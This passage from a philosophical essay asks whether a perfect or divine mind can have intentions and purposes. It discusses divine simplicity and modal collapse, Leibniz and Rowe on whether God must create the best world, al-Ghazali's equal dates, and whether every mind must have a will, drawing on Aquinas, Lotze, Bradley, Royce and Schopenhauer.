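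This seems to me the right kind of answer to the comparison with speed. Nora's search looked purposeful because she would look on the second shelf if the first was empty. That is a fact about what her behaviour depends on, and the same kind of fact could be true of an agent who never had to look anywhere.

### Words with partly the same meaning

Some theologians hold that words such as "intend" mean the same for God as for us, and others that they apply to God only by analogy or as symbols. Alston thinks the meanings partly overlap, as those of "sonnet" and "limerick" do in both including the idea of a poem. He states the core that human and divine intentions share as a set of conditionals, such as that if an agent favours a goal and takes some act to be a way of achieving it, the agent will tend to do that act. Without at least this much in common, he says, we would rightly doubt that God's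 states should be called purposes and intentions.

The definitions are circular, because an intentional action is defined as one that comes from attitudes, tendencies and volitions, and these are defined as the states that lead to intentional actions. Alston doubts that we can avoid this circularity in the human case by defining the states through bodily movements, because people who are talking intend to say certain things but rarely intend to move their tongues in particular ways. He accepts the circularity and says that functionalism shows how these concepts are connected without reducing them to anything simpler.

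The circularity matters less in the human case, because we know from experience what it is like to want something. For God, Alston finds only two links between the system and anything outside it: God knows whatever is true, and whatever God wills is true. He calls the resulting concepts "very thin". We understand human intentions partly by seeing them survive setbacks or last for years before they have any result, and a timeless God's volitions do neither. Alston thinks people who pray need to imagine a God who finds things out and reacts to them, but should take this picture as a metaphor.

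Thin concepts of intention may be enough here. They leave out nearly everything Bratman means by an intention, but they still allow for an agent that does one thing for the sake of another.

### One God and two possible worlds

Alston's model requires several states that depend on one another, and he was reluctant to accept that God is as free of distinctions as Aquinas believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Simplicity* explains the doctrine as holding that God is omniscience rather than having it, and that each of his attributes is identical to all the others. It is hard to see how a pro-attitude could lead to a volition if they were the same thing.

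Another difficulty concerns what God might have done instead. Suppose he could have made a world with horses and no unicorns, or one with unicorns and no horses, and he made the one with horses. The natural explanation is that he intended to make horses, and that he would have intended to make unicorns if he had made the other world.

But if God is simple, his intention is identical to God, who exists necessarily and is the same in every possible world. So if he intends there to be horses, he intends it in every possible world, and since an all-powerful being's intentions cannot fail, there would have to be horses. Philosophers call this modal collapse, because everything actual turns out to be necessary. Spinoza would have accepted this, but most theists want to say that God could have made something else.

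The usual reply distinguishes facts about a thing itself from facts that also depend on something else. Pruss illustrates this in *On Three Problems of Divine Simplicity*. Fred's horrible pain is a fact about Fred himself, but whether John is taller than Fred also depends on Fred's height, so John could stop being taller without changing if Fred grew. Perhaps "God intends horses" is like "John is taller than Fred", and is true partly because of the horses.

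On this view, the argument for modal collapse contains a mistake. The number of planets is eight, and eight is necessarily even, but it doesn't follow that there had to be an even number of planets. The phrase "God's act of creating horses" might likewise refer to something necessary by describing effects that are not necessary.

### Schmid's objections

In *From Modal Collapse to Providential Collapse*, Schmid (2022) agrees that this reply can avoid modal collapse, but only if God's act leaves open which world will result. He thinks this causes two new problems.

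One problem is circularity. When someone makes a thing intentionally, her intention is part of the reason it exists. So there are horses partly because God intended them. But according to the reply, God counts as having intended horses because there are horses. Timelessness doesn't help, since Schmid is talking about what explains what, not what happens first.

A defender of divine simplicity could say that God's intention gets its object from outside, as a photograph does. Photographs of identical twins can be exactly alike, and each is still of the twin who stood in front of the camera. But a photograph comes from its subject, whereas an intention is supposed to produce its object. If a builder used the same drawing for a cottage and a palace, and it fitted both equally well, the drawing would not explain why either building had the shape it did.

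Schmid calls his other argument providential collapse. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If everything about an agent and its acts leaves open which of a huge range of effects will follow, the agent does not control which one follows.
2. If God is simple, everything about God and his act leaves open which of a huge range of worlds will follow.
3. So if God is simple, he does not control which world follows.
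4. But God does control this, so he is not simple.

His examples include a person who presses the button on a lottery machine. She causes some number to come up, but has no control over which number it is.

Schmid argues that this does not also rule out human freedom as libertarians understand it. They think that nothing determines a free choice in advance, so everything about Nora before she chooses leaves it open whether she will build in brick or in stone. Schmid replies that it matters when the chance comes in. If it comes before or during Nora's decision, her decision can still settle what she orders, but she loses control if it comes afterwards, as when she turns a steering wheel and the car's wheels swivel at random. Libertarians generally agree. Nothing varies in a simple God, so Schmid thinks the chance can only come after the act.

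### Intentions that include creatures

One way to resist is to deny that God's act is contained entirely within God. *Activity, Identity, and God* (Grant and Spencer 2015) sets out five readings of Aquinas on which divine acts are identical to God. Much depends on whether the same act could have had a different object. If Kristen chooses ice cream, most people would say that choosing cookies would have been a different choice. If God's acts are like this, and his willing of horses is identical to him, then a God who had willed unicorns would have been a different God. One reading of Aquinas accepts this, and adds that nothing in God's *nature* required him to will horses.

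On another reading, God could have willed unicorns by the very same act. W. Matthews Grant has defended a third view in other papers, on which God's acts towards actual creatures are not wholly in God. God's act of creating horses consists of God, the horses and the horses' dependence on him. This dependence changes nothing in God, just as Nora can come to admire Sappho without changing Sappho.

This relational account has a good answer to the lottery machine objection. The machine picks a number after someone has pressed the button, but on this account God's act includes the horses' coming from him, so chance cannot determine whether they follow from it. Grant also compares God with a free agent as libertarians conceive of one, who is the same up to the moment of choice whatever she then does. If Nora can control her choice without anything earlier settling it, perhaps God can control which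 creatures exist without anything in him settling it.

Schmid could reply that Nora at least ends up with a decision in her, while God has nothing in him that he would not have had anyway. It is hard to say whether this difference matters for control, but it matters more for intention. God can have a reason to make horses, since horses are good, but in both worlds he has that reason and an equally good reason to make unicorns. On the relational account, God made horses and had a reason to, but it is hard to explain how he was aiming at horses.

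Grant and Spencer also consider the objection that such a God could not consciously know or love his creatures, because nothing in him would correspond to their existence. They suggest that to do so, God might need only his ideas of all possible things and his presence to the actual ones. If so, God's idea of a horse is the same whether or not horses exist, and the whole difference between conceiving of a horse and being aware of a real one lies outside him. Human awareness doesn't seem to work like that, but Grant and Spencer see no reason why God's should resemble it.

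### Recent replies

Shields (2024), in *Simply providential*, tries to avoid the circularity by proposing that God determines his own relations to creatures that do not yet exist. Someone who wants a sandwich is already related to it before making it, and the sandwich comes about because of that relation. God could likewise relate himself in one way to possible horses and in another to possible unicorns, without any difference in his essence. Shields adds that Christians already accept distinct relations within a simple God, since they hold that the three persons of the Trinity are such relations.

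This gives God an intention that explains the horses. But Echavarría (2025) objects in *Aquinas on Providence, Control, and Divine Simplicity* that God's will then differs between the two worlds, because it includes a relation in one that it lacks in the other. Many defenders of simplicity hold that God is exactly the same in every possible world. Some followers of Aquinas deny this, and Shields's proposal will appeal most to those who agree with them.

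Huneeus (2024) argues in *Divine Simplicity and the Theory of Action* that even human choices are partly outside the person who makes them. When he decides to press the space bar, he doesn't choose the exact spot where his finger will land. Many movements would fit his volition, and the one he makes supplies the specific detail. Similarly, God's one necessary volition might be to share his goodness. Horses and unicorns would fit that volition equally well, and the horses that exist supply the detail.

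But people don't usually intend details of this kind. If Huneeus were asked why he pressed the left side of the bar, he would presumably say that he hadn't meant to press that side in particular. If horses are like the left side of the bar, God intended to share his goodness but did not intend to make horses. Huneeus suggests that agents become committed to whatever they have done, as parents do to the children they have, and he compares God's commitment to a covenant. That might explain why God cares about horses now that they exist, but not why he made them.

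Huneeus admits that God's knowledge is harder to explain than God's will. He borrows Anscombe's example of musicians who play too fast to listen to each note but still know which notes they have played, because they are the ones playing them. God might likewise know horses by making them. But a pianist doesn't know in this way exactly where on each key her finger landed, and on Huneeus's account God would have to know that kind of detail. He replies that God, unlike a pianist, may be completely transparent to himself.

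Echavarría replies only to the argument about control, and leaves the circularity problem for another article. He denies that just any world could follow from God's act, because God aims at his own goodness, and a world that reflects it needs many kinds of being, including some that can fail. He also argues that control doesn't require settling every detail. He imagines a perfect tennis player who enters a tournament out of generosity. The player doesn't determine who signs up or how each rally goes, but he has a stroke that can win any point, so he is certain to win the title.

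But the player does not create his opponents, and Echavarría grants that God needs control over creation itself. On this point he argues that the burden of proof is on Schmid, because God acts intentionally, his effects depend on him, he knows that they do, and he would have had a reason to make whichever world he made. But all this is equally true in the horse world and the unicorn world, so it doesn't show that God controls which of them exists. Similarly, a woman who has arranged for her niece to win a prize whichever lottery number comes up has a reason to welcome any number, but she hasn't picked the one that does.

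The accounts disagree about what would have been different if there had been unicorns instead of horses:

| View | Different in God | Different outside God |
|---|---|---|
| God is not simple | His intention | The creatures |
| Relational account | Nothing | The creatures and their dependence on him |
| Shields | His relation to possible creatures, but not his essence | The creatures, because of that relation |
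| Huneeus | Nothing | The creatures that fulfil his wish to share his goodness |
| Echavarría | Nothing | Which of the worlds suited to his aims exists |

If God is intrinsically the same in every possible world, he can still act for an end that he has in all of them, such as sharing his goodness. It is much harder to see how he could intend to make horses rather than unicorns. Timelessness does not create this difficulty, because a timeless God with distinct volitions could intend horses in one world and unicorns in another, in the way Alston's model describes.

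Rogers (2020), in *An Anselmian Approach to Divine Simplicity*, also thinks the defence based on facts outside God has problems, but she keeps the doctrine of simplicity by accepting that God inevitably does what is best. If the best world has horses, God could not have made the unicorn world, so his intention never has to vary.

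## If a mind always sees and does what is best, does it still choose?

Rogers keeps God simple by accepting that he inevitably does what is best, but this creates another problem. Suppose that Nora always knows which option is best and is so good that she always takes it. Her will then seems unable to reject anything her judgment approves, so we can predict what she will do from her judgment alone, without considering her will.

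The comparison slightly understates the clerk's role, because the forms do need a stamp. Likewise, Nora needs something to take her from judging that the umbrella is best to getting it out of the cupboard. But if it can only follow her judgement, it is not obvious that she chooses anything.

### Leibniz on reasons that incline

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God considered all the possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things could have been, and created the best one. In an appendix to his *Theodicy* (1710), he accepted that anyone who does not choose the best lacks power, knowledge or goodness. He denied that this made his God like Spinoza's, from whom everything follows as the properties of a triangle follow from its nature. In *Moral Necessity* (2004), Robert Adams quotes him contrasting "the necessity that obliges the wise to do good" with the blind necessity that he found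 in Spinoza. Leibniz often said that motives "incline without necessitating".

William Rowe, who wrote an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, thinks Leibniz meant only that God's choice of the best does not become necessary in itself merely because it follows necessarily from his wisdom and goodness. Similarly, if John is a bachelor, it follows necessarily that he is unmarried, but he did not have to be unmarried, because he could have married. On this reading, Leibniz does not claim that God could feel the pull of the best world and still make another, though his words suggest it.

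The difficulty is that John could have married, whereas God could not have been imperfect. Leibniz regarded both of these as necessary truths:

1. If God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good, he chooses the best possible world.
2. God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good.

Whatever follows from necessary truths is itself necessary, so the choice Leibniz's God makes is necessary. If freedom requires a real possibility of choosing otherwise, this God is not free.

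In *Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Inclining but not Necessitating Reasons*, Garcia (2022) attributes to Leibniz a different idea of freedom, on which an agent is free to the extent that she does what she judges best out of several options, each of which she could have brought about if she had judged it best. Leibniz's God could have made a world of unicorns if he had thought it the best. Even if he could not have thought so, the condition need not be empty. A mathematician's belief in a theorem can depend on the proof she followed, even though the theorem could not have been false. God's act could depend on his judgement in the same way, unlike the angles of a triangle, which don't depend on what anyone thinks is good, so he can have a purpose even if he has no alternative.

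Samuel Clarke, an English theologian who defended Isaac Newton's views against Leibniz, wanted God to have more freedom than this. Leibniz had compared an agent's motives to weights on a balance, and Clarke objected that a balance is "entirely passive" while an agent moves itself. He thought God cannot help approving what is best, but that doing it is a separate exercise of power. If God has promised not to destroy the world on a particular day, he will certainly keep the promise, but he still has the power to break it.

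Rowe points out that having the strength to act otherwise is not enough for freedom. Clarke himself said that a free agent must be able to *choose* otherwise, but also that a perfect being could not possibly choose to do wrong. Clarke's God is therefore no freer to do wrong than Leibniz's.

### Rowe's argument

Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, concluded that if one of the worlds God can create is the best, then God was not free to create a different one or to create nothing. His nature required him to create that world, so we have "no basis for thanking him".

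Thomas Senor disagrees with Rowe about gratitude. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes an example in which a kind aunt keeps sending her nephew generous presents and, because of her upbringing and religious convictions, isn't really able to stop. Senor thinks the nephew still ought to thank her, since we owe thanks to anyone who benefits us intentionally. Rowe could answer that the aunt helped form her character, whereas God had no part in forming his. Whoever is right about gratitude, the aunt still sends the presents to please her nephew, and Rowe's God still makes the best world because it is the best.

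Other philosophers reject the idea that freedom requires alternatives. Richard Swinburne held that a person is perfectly free if reason alone governs what they do, and Thomas Talbott has argued that God is the freest of all beings. On views like these, a being that acts from its own nature, without outside interference, is free even if that nature allows only one act.

Wes Morriston objects with the story of Bonnie Chance, a finite person who comes into existence by pure luck, with a nature that prevents her from choosing anything except what reason and morality require. He thinks she is clearly not free, because her nature, rather than she herself, is responsible for her good behaviour. Believers in divine simplicity can reply that God and his nature are the same thing, so it makes no sense to say that one restricts the other, though this reply does not apply to Bonnie. But if she pulls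 a child out of a pond, she surely does it to save the child, so she has a purpose even if she is not free.

### Must a perfect being make the best?

Perhaps there is no best world. Aquinas thought that God could always have made a better one, and many philosophers now agree. If so, Leibniz's God, who always chooses the best, would have no world to choose, since every world would be worse than some other.

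Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an all-powerful and all-knowing creator called Jove, whom Rowe discusses at length. Jove numbers the good worlds from the least good upward and uses a randomising device to pick one, which turns out to be world 777. Juno does the same and gets world 999, which makes her luckier than Jove but not a better person. The Howard-Snyders concluded that Jove could be morally unsurpassable even though he could have made a better world.

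Their third creator, Thor, makes world 888 because he sees that it is better than Jove's, but they denied that this made him a morally better creator. Rowe disagreed. In his version of the story, Thor refuses to consider any world up to number 800 when he could make a better one, then picks world 888 at random from the rest. Thor has higher standards than Jove, so he seems morally better. But someone else could have higher standards than Thor, and so on without end. Rowe concluded that if there is a better world than any given world, no perfect being creates a world.

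Some theists answer that nobody can blame God for failing to make the best world if there isn't one. Rowe agrees, but objects that God would still have made a world when he could have made a better one. This seems harsh on a creator who has to stop somewhere. If he refused every world he could improve on, he would make nothing, which is worse than making world 777.

Bruce Langtry thinks that in this situation a creator should settle for a world that is good enough. The standard can't be too low, because world 1, as Rowe describes it, might contain only a single moment of pleasure in the life of some lower animal, and a creator who chose that would not be perfectly good. But wherever the standard is set, a creator who meets it has an aim. Jove used the device to get a good world, although he was not aiming at world 777 until the device had picked it.

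Adams (1972) argued in *Must God Create the Best?* that God need not create the best world even if there is one. He imagines a world whose inhabitants have lives worth living, would not have been happier in any other world, and would not exist in the best one. They can't complain that God should have made the best world, because he would then have left them out. The inhabitants of the best world can't complain either, because they never exist.

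Making something less good than one could might still show a defect of character. Plato thought only envy would explain it. Adams replies that Jews and Christians count grace as a virtue, and he defines grace as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved. Religious people tend to thank God for their existence as an undeserved favour rather than praise his judgement in choosing them.

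Rowe answers that this shows at most that God has no *duty* to create the best, and a perfect being might do more than its duty. The reply has some force, but it assumes that a perfect being would always compare its options. Suppose Ines takes home an old dog from a shelter because she has grown fond of it. Learning that there is a healthier and cleverer dog in the next cage would not make her fondness a mistake. Adams's God could similarly make people because he wanted to love *them*. He would have a reason to make them even if he had no reason to think that nothing else was better.

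### Two identical dates

Rowe concedes in a note that if several worlds were equally good and none were better, God could freely choose one of them. Edward Wierenga thought this was a poor sort of freedom, since it means that "God is free only when it does not matter what he does". It is also unclear how a mind that always acts for the best reason could act at all when the reasons are equal.

The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111) argued against philosophers who believed that the world had always existed. Averroes, in *Tahafut Al-Tahafut*, repeats their argument that if God had once existed without the world, nothing could explain why the world began when it did and not earlier, because every moment would have been equally suitable to an eternal God.

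Al-Ghazali replied that what a will does is distinguish between things that are alike. He asks us to imagine a man who badly wants to eat a date and has two in front of him, exactly alike, but can take only one. The man has no reason to prefer either, yet he obviously takes one. If he could act only on a preference, he would go hungry, like the donkey in the later story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bales of hay.

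Leibniz and Clarke argued over the same question in their letters of 1715 and 1716. Clarke's example was two particles of matter that are exactly alike. God puts one here and the other there, and nothing would be different if he had swapped them, so the only reason for the arrangement is that God willed it. Clarke thought God would have no power of choice if he couldn't choose unless something inclined him towards one option. Leibniz replied in his third letter that God's power of choosing instead rests on his having a reason that agrees with his wisdom.

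Leibniz also denied that anyone could face a choice between perfectly equal options. He thought that no two things were exactly alike, and described a friend who spent a long time running around the garden at Herrenhausen and failed to find two identical leaves. He supposed that when a person steps over a threshold with the left foot for no apparent reason, some unnoticed perception or feeling has inclined them to do so. He also held that if two incompatible things were equally good, God would make neither.

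Leibniz's appeal to sufficient reason should be kept separate from his claim that no two things are exactly alike, though *West or Best?* describes them as closely linked. Two leaves can have different veins and still be equally good. Finding a difference between the dates would help the hungry man only if it gave him a reason to prefer one.

The rule that God makes neither is even harder to accept. If either date is better than nothing, leaving both is the one option the man has a clear reason to reject. Leibniz would presumably say that God never faces such a tie between worlds, because exactly one is best. That would solve the problem for God, but it doesn't show that someone who did face a tie should do nothing.

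Averroes thought that al-Ghazali had misdescribed the man's choice. The man prefers taking a date to leaving both, but he does not prefer one date to the other, because either will satisfy him. This seems right, and it removes much of the mystery. The man can say that he took a date because he was hungry, and that he had no particular reason for taking the one on the left. Anscombe allowed that "No particular reason" is sometimes a perfectly good answer. He still took the left-hand date intentionally, in order to eat.

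Most difficult choices are not like this. William Mann imagines Teresa, who could either serve the dying poor in Calcutta or have a great career in opera. Neither life is better, but they aren't exactly equal, since one more superb performance of *Tosca* would not settle the matter in favour of opera. Whichever she chooses, she will have a reason she would not have had for the other. If worlds are like Teresa's careers, a creator who made horses could have done so for something only horses have. Some philosophers add that God might simply like one world more. Brian Leftow argues that it would be more rational for God to act on such a preference than to ignore it and choose at random.

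### Kant's holy will

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that the same moral laws apply to a perfectly good will as to human beings. Human beings need these laws as commands because they often want to do something else. A perfectly good will already wills what the laws require, so it doesn't need to be commanded, much as artists don't need a sign telling them not to eat the paint. Kant wrote that for such a will, "*ought* is here out of place".

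Kant holds that God has a will. He says that only the thought of what is good can move a holy will, so it acts for a reason but doesn't need to push itself. A mother who gets up in the night to feed her baby may have to drag herself out of bed. If she woke up rested and eager, she would have the same purpose and find it easier to carry out.

### A mind for which everything possible is actual

Another of Kant's ideas, the "intuitive" understanding, is a greater threat to purpose. In *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant says that human knowledge has two sources, concepts that let us think of a thing and senses that present it to us. We distinguish what is possible from what is actual because we can have a concept of something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn. An intuitive understanding would not need two sources. Everything it knew would exist, and it could not think that any of those things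 might not have existed.

Leibniz's God could not have an intuitive understanding, because he considers many worlds and makes one of them, and an intuitive understanding would have no unmade worlds to consider.

Kant introduced the idea of an intuitive understanding to explain why people see purposes in nature. In a blade of grass, the character of the parts seems to depend on the whole plant. Human beings understand wholes by starting from the parts, so we can make sense of this only by supposing that an idea of the whole guided the making of the parts, as an architect's idea guides the building of a house. An intuitive understanding would start from the whole and would not need to suppose this. Kant concluded that minds like ours have to think of the grass as made on purpose by an intelligent cause, but that we cannot know whether it was.

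He thought that this was true of any finite mind of the same kind as ours, however superior, and that it was absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain a blade of grass without purposes. (Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which appeared in 1859, has made this look like a rash prediction.)

It is hard to see how an intuitive understanding could have purposes of its own. Kant defines a purpose as the product of a cause that works from an idea of its effect. An architect can aim to build a house because she can think of one that doesn't exist yet. A mind that could think only of houses that exist would have no such idea to guide it. It might approve of every house, as Avicenna's God is content with whatever comes from him, but approving of something is different from aiming at it. Kant claims only that the idea of such a mind involves no contradiction, so theists don't have to accept that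 God is like this. If they do, they probably can't also say that God acts for purposes in anything like the human sense.

### Alternatives, effort and reasons

People who doubt that a perfect mind chooses may worry that it has no alternatives, makes no effort, or has no reasons of its own beyond what its nature dictates. The example of the man with the dates can help separate these worries.

Suppose someone has glued the right-hand date to the plate. The man doesn't notice, and takes the left-hand one. He couldn't have taken the other date, but he still took this one in order to eat. If he had known about the glue, he would have had less to decide, but he would have taken the same date for the same reason. He must understand that he will stay hungry if he doesn't eat, which means thinking about something that isn't going to happen. So intention does not seem to require that the agent could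 do otherwise. It probably does require the ability to *think* of things being otherwise, which Leibniz's God has and an intuitive understanding lacks.

Now suppose the dates belong to somebody else. One man leaves them alone after a long struggle, and another does so without feeling tempted. Nelson Pike thought that true moral perfection involves being able to do wrong and having the strength of character not to. If he is right, the first man may deserve credit that the second does not. But both leave the dates alone intentionally, so that the owner can have them.

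It is much harder to act intentionally without a reason. If the man wants neither date and his hand closes on one in a spasm, he has not taken it intentionally. He needs some reason for taking a date, even if it is only that he likes them, but he does not need a reason for taking that one rather than the other. The reason can come from his nature, as hunger does, even though he didn't choose it.

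A mind that always sees and does what is best has plenty of reasons for what it does. If deciding means settling on one of several options it regards as open, such a mind may never decide anything except when no single option is best. But when it does the best thing because it is best, it acts intentionally and for a purpose.

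## Must every mind have a will and purposes?

A perfect mind can have a purpose if it does the best thing because it is best. It doesn't follow that every mind has purposes, and some philosophers have described a mind that is aware of everything but has no aims. Aquinas thought that anything with an intellect must at least have a will.

In *Whether there is will in God*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas begins with things that have no mind. He thought everything has a natural tendency towards whatever completes it. It moves towards this when it lacks it and rests when it has it, as an acorn grows into an oak and then remains one. An intellect has the same tendency towards any good it understands. It seeks the good when it lacks it and rests in it when it has it, and both seeking and resting belong to the will. Aquinas concludes that God has a will because God has an intellect.

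Aquinas gives a shorter argument in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*. The proper object of the will is a good that someone has understood, so a mind that understands good must also will it. He adds that more perfect understanding is more delightful, so God must delight in his own understanding, and this kind of delight comes through the will.

The comparison with acorns depends on a theory of nature that few people now accept, but the shorter argument doesn't need it. A better objection is that people can recognise a good without caring about it. A valuer at an auction house may see that one vase is finer than another and not mind if somebody drops both. Aquinas could reply that she knows it is a good vase but does not think it would be good for the vase to survive, and that if she did, she would have at least a weak inclination to catch it. This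 is disputable, because people with severe depression sometimes say that it would be good to see their friends but that they feel no inclination to. But if judging something good counts as a pro-attitude, as it does for Davidson, a mind that makes such judgements has pro-attitudes whether or not it feels anything.

Even if every intellect has a will in Aquinas's sense, some intellects might never do anything, because he counts resting in a good as willing. He has to count it to answer the objection that a perfect being has no will, since will is a kind of appetite and a perfect being has no appetite for things it lacks. He replies that the will also loves and delights in what it already has. A cat asleep in the sun, if it wanted nothing more, would be doing something like this without acting for any purpose. To show that God acts for an end, Aquinas needs his separate claim that God gives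 his goodness to other things.

Colin McGinn (2015) argues in the other direction in *The Mind of God*. He reasons that if God sent his son to save us, God must have wanted us to be saved and believed that this would save us. So God has desires, though McGinn thinks God has no needs, because a being with needs would be vulnerable. McGinn calls God "not purely contemplative or passive", but he bases this on what the main religions say about God, not on the nature of minds, so his argument would not apply to a mind that only contemplated.

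### Fichte and Lotze on selves without limits

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that will was essential to minds, but he identified God with the moral order of the world, not with a person who had arranged it. In an essay of 1798 he argued that believers had found personality and consciousness in themselves, and that nobody could think of either without limits. By ascribing them to God, believers had turned God into another finite being. Fichte's critics accused him of atheism, and he lost his professorship at Jena in 1799.

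In Fichte's system, a self becomes aware of itself only by meeting something that limits it, and it cannot know anything without striving. Every actual self is therefore finite and strives. So Fichte could agree that every mind has a will, but for him this is a reason to deny that any mind is unlimited.

Hermann Lotze, who lectured on religion at Göttingen in the 1870s, thought nearly the opposite. In *Outlines of the Philosophy of Religion*, he argues that "I" and "not-I" cannot both get their meaning from their contrast with each other. If each word meant only "the opposite of the other", neither would mean anything, and a mind would have no reason to apply one to itself rather than the other. So something else must first mark out what is mine, and Lotze thought this was feeling.

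Lotze asks us to imagine a superior spirit that knows everything, including its own nature, but cannot feel pleasure or pain, so nothing matters to it more than anything else. It knows that in its own case the knower and the thing known are the same, but it also knows this is true of millions of other beings. Lotze thought it would have no motive to treat one of these cases as special and call it "I". He thought that even an animal of the lowest kind, which knows almost nothing about itself, never confuses itself with the rest of the world, because it feels its own pain.

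Fichte's followers could say that a mind still needs something outside it to start it thinking. Lotze answers that even in human beings, only the outside world's effects, such as sensations, enter consciousness, and these are states of the mind that has them. He concludes that people can contrast themselves with their own states, and that an infinite mind could do the same. He grants that human thinking needs a push from outside to get started. But anyone who explains the physical world has to accept some initial motion without explanation, and Lotze asks for the same concession about God's thinking.

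Lotze concludes that only an infinite being could be fully a person. Human beings forget most of what has happened to them, act in haste and later hardly recognise the action as their own, and cannot recover the enthusiasms of their youth. They also keep asking what they really are, without finding a satisfactory answer. Lotze thinks that these failures come from being finite, and that an infinite mind would have none of them.

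McTaggart (1901), in *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, accepts that we can't explain a self entirely by what lies outside it, but denies that a self could therefore exist with nothing outside it. A hill is not made out of the surrounding low ground, yet it could not exist without lower ground somewhere.

His own view is that the Absolute, meaning reality as a whole, is a unity of persons without being a person. He compares it to a college, which can't say "I am" although each of its members can. In the sense of "conscious" that he draws from Hegel, a mind can be conscious only of something different from itself, and nothing is different from the whole. He admits that this doesn't refute Lotze, because the only thinking we know directly is our own, and an all-embracing mind might be conscious in some other way.

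Lotze's indifferent spirit, a mind that knows everything and favours nothing, is more relevant to will than the quarrel about selves. Aquinas would say such a mind is impossible. Lotze grants it for the sake of argument and denies only that it would think of itself as "I". That denial is doubtful, because a spirit that knows everything presumably knows which of those millions of beings it is, and can then distinguish itself from the others without feeling anything.

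If Lotze is right, though, any mind with a sense of self must also have feelings, and so must find some things better than others. It could still lack purposes, because it could be pleased with everything as it is. Lotze did believe that God made the world by an act of will, but one that never had to be roused. He warned against modelling it on human willing, which is roused when we want to change something or when something threatens what we have.

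### Can reality as a whole want anything?

In England, two philosophers who shared McTaggart's interest in the Absolute denied that it has a will. F. H. Bradley, in *Appearance and Reality* (1893), described it as a single experience that includes everything. He thought that willing begins with a gap between an idea and the facts, and ends when the facts match the idea. On Sunday evening Nora has an idea of herself arriving dry, and on Monday she makes it true. The Absolute has no such gap, because every idea and every fact is already part of it. Nora's willing takes place within the Absolute, which does not itself will anything. Bradley called the Absolute super-personal, meaning that it is more than a person rather than less.

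Bernard Bosanquet reached a similar view about purpose in *The Principle of Individuality and Value* (1912). He thought that having a purpose means being incomplete and seeking something further, which is impossible for a whole that includes everything. He preferred to ask how much value the whole has rather than whether it fulfils anyone's aim. He also didn't think that order always needs a planner. A civilisation is highly organised, but it goes far beyond anything its builders had in mind.

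Both men use a form of the argument from need, which works better against the Absolute than it did against God. The best reply to Spinoza and Avicenna was that a giver can act for someone else's good, as Ines did when she paid for a stranger's operation. The Absolute can't do this, because there is nobody else. Any stranger it wanted to heal would be part of it, so the Absolute would also lack the health that the stranger lacked.

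But the argument excludes only a will that seeks. Bradley thought it likely that the Absolute contains more pleasure than pain, and Aquinas would probably have counted a mind's delight in everything it has as an act of will. If so, they disagree less about what a perfect mind is like than about whether to call this delight "will".

The American philosopher Josiah Royce wanted to keep the word "purpose". In *The World and the Individual* (1899 and 1901) he argued that having an idea is less like having a picture than like singing a tune to oneself, with a purpose that each note partly carries out. He thought our ideas about the world are also purposes, which our limited experience only partly fulfils. Royce held that to be real is to be what would fulfil them completely, and that the Absolute is the experience in which all of them are fulfilled. The Absolute takes in the whole of time at once,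 much as a listener hears a phrase and not just the latest note. So at any given date, much of what fulfils its purpose is still in the future, but the Absolute does not have to wait to experience it.

People's purposes conflict, and it is hard to see how one experience could fulfil both a burglar's and a householder's. Royce answered that finite people only partly understand what they are after. He may be right about the burglar, but the claim that all purposes are fulfilled is then much less interesting, because the burglar would hardly recognise his purpose as fulfilled.

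The tune is a good reply to Bosanquet, who would say that a purpose already fulfilled is no longer a purpose. A woman singing it is not trying to reach the end, and her purpose does not disappear as she fulfils it. Her singing is purposeful because her wish to sing that tune determines the notes and their order. If she had wanted another tune, she would have sung other notes. So for Royce's Absolute to have a purpose, the world must be as it is *because* the Absolute wills it. Royce believed this, but the Absolute's satisfaction does not show it, since an Absolute that merely enjoyed the world would be just as satisfied.

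### Striving without an aim

Aquinas held that will follows from intellect. Arthur Schopenhauer reversed the order. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that everything is fundamentally will. We know our own bodies from the outside, as we know stones, but also from the inside, as things that want and strive. He thought stones, plants and planets have the same inner nature, though almost always without any knowledge. In his view, intellect appeared only when some animals became complex enough to need it to find food.

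Schopenhauer gave the examples of a young bird that builds a nest with no idea of the eggs it will hold, and a young spider that spins a web with no idea of flies. He also held that each particular act of will has a purpose but that willing as a whole has none. Nora can say why she wants the umbrella and why she wants to stay dry, but she can't say why she wants anything at all, and Schopenhauer thought that question had no answer. He thought that heavy things also press towards a centre without any final purpose, and that they would still press inwards if all the matter in the universe had collected into one lump.

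Aquinas would have classed all this as natural appetite. He agreed that things without knowledge can act for ends, but only because someone with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. Schopenhauer knew that he was stretching the word "will", and defended this by saying that he was naming a whole family of forces after the member we know best. But he stretched it a long way. Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply to the spider, which can't give a reason, or to the lump of matter. Since Darwin, biologists have also been able to explain the web without a will. Spiders whose webs caught flies left more young, which is why spiders still make webs, and in that sense the webs are for catching flies.

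Schopenhauer's will is a poor candidate for a perfect mind. Aquinas's God could rest in a good without seeking anything, but Schopenhauer's will never stops seeking. It suffers from the lack that Spinoza thought all purposes involve, yet it has no final purpose.

### Awareness without plans

Non-dual Hindu thought treats awareness without striving as fundamental. Its highest reality, Brahman, is traditionally being, consciousness and bliss. In *The Atheist Matrix of Polytheism*, Brook Ziporyn (2025), a scholar of Chinese philosophy and religion, describes this consciousness as awareness in a broader sense, which allows all conscious events to happen, and "not purposeful problem-solving intelligence". A person lying in bed and listening to the rain, without wanting it to stop or go on, may have something a little like it. Ziporyn's description fits Sankara's view that the creation of the world,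 playful or not, is no concern of the highest reality.

It is awkward to describe such a consciousness as blissful and also say that it has no will at all, since Aquinas would treat bliss as the will resting in its object. But bliss is not a purpose, and the listener may be perfectly happy without listening in order to achieve anything.

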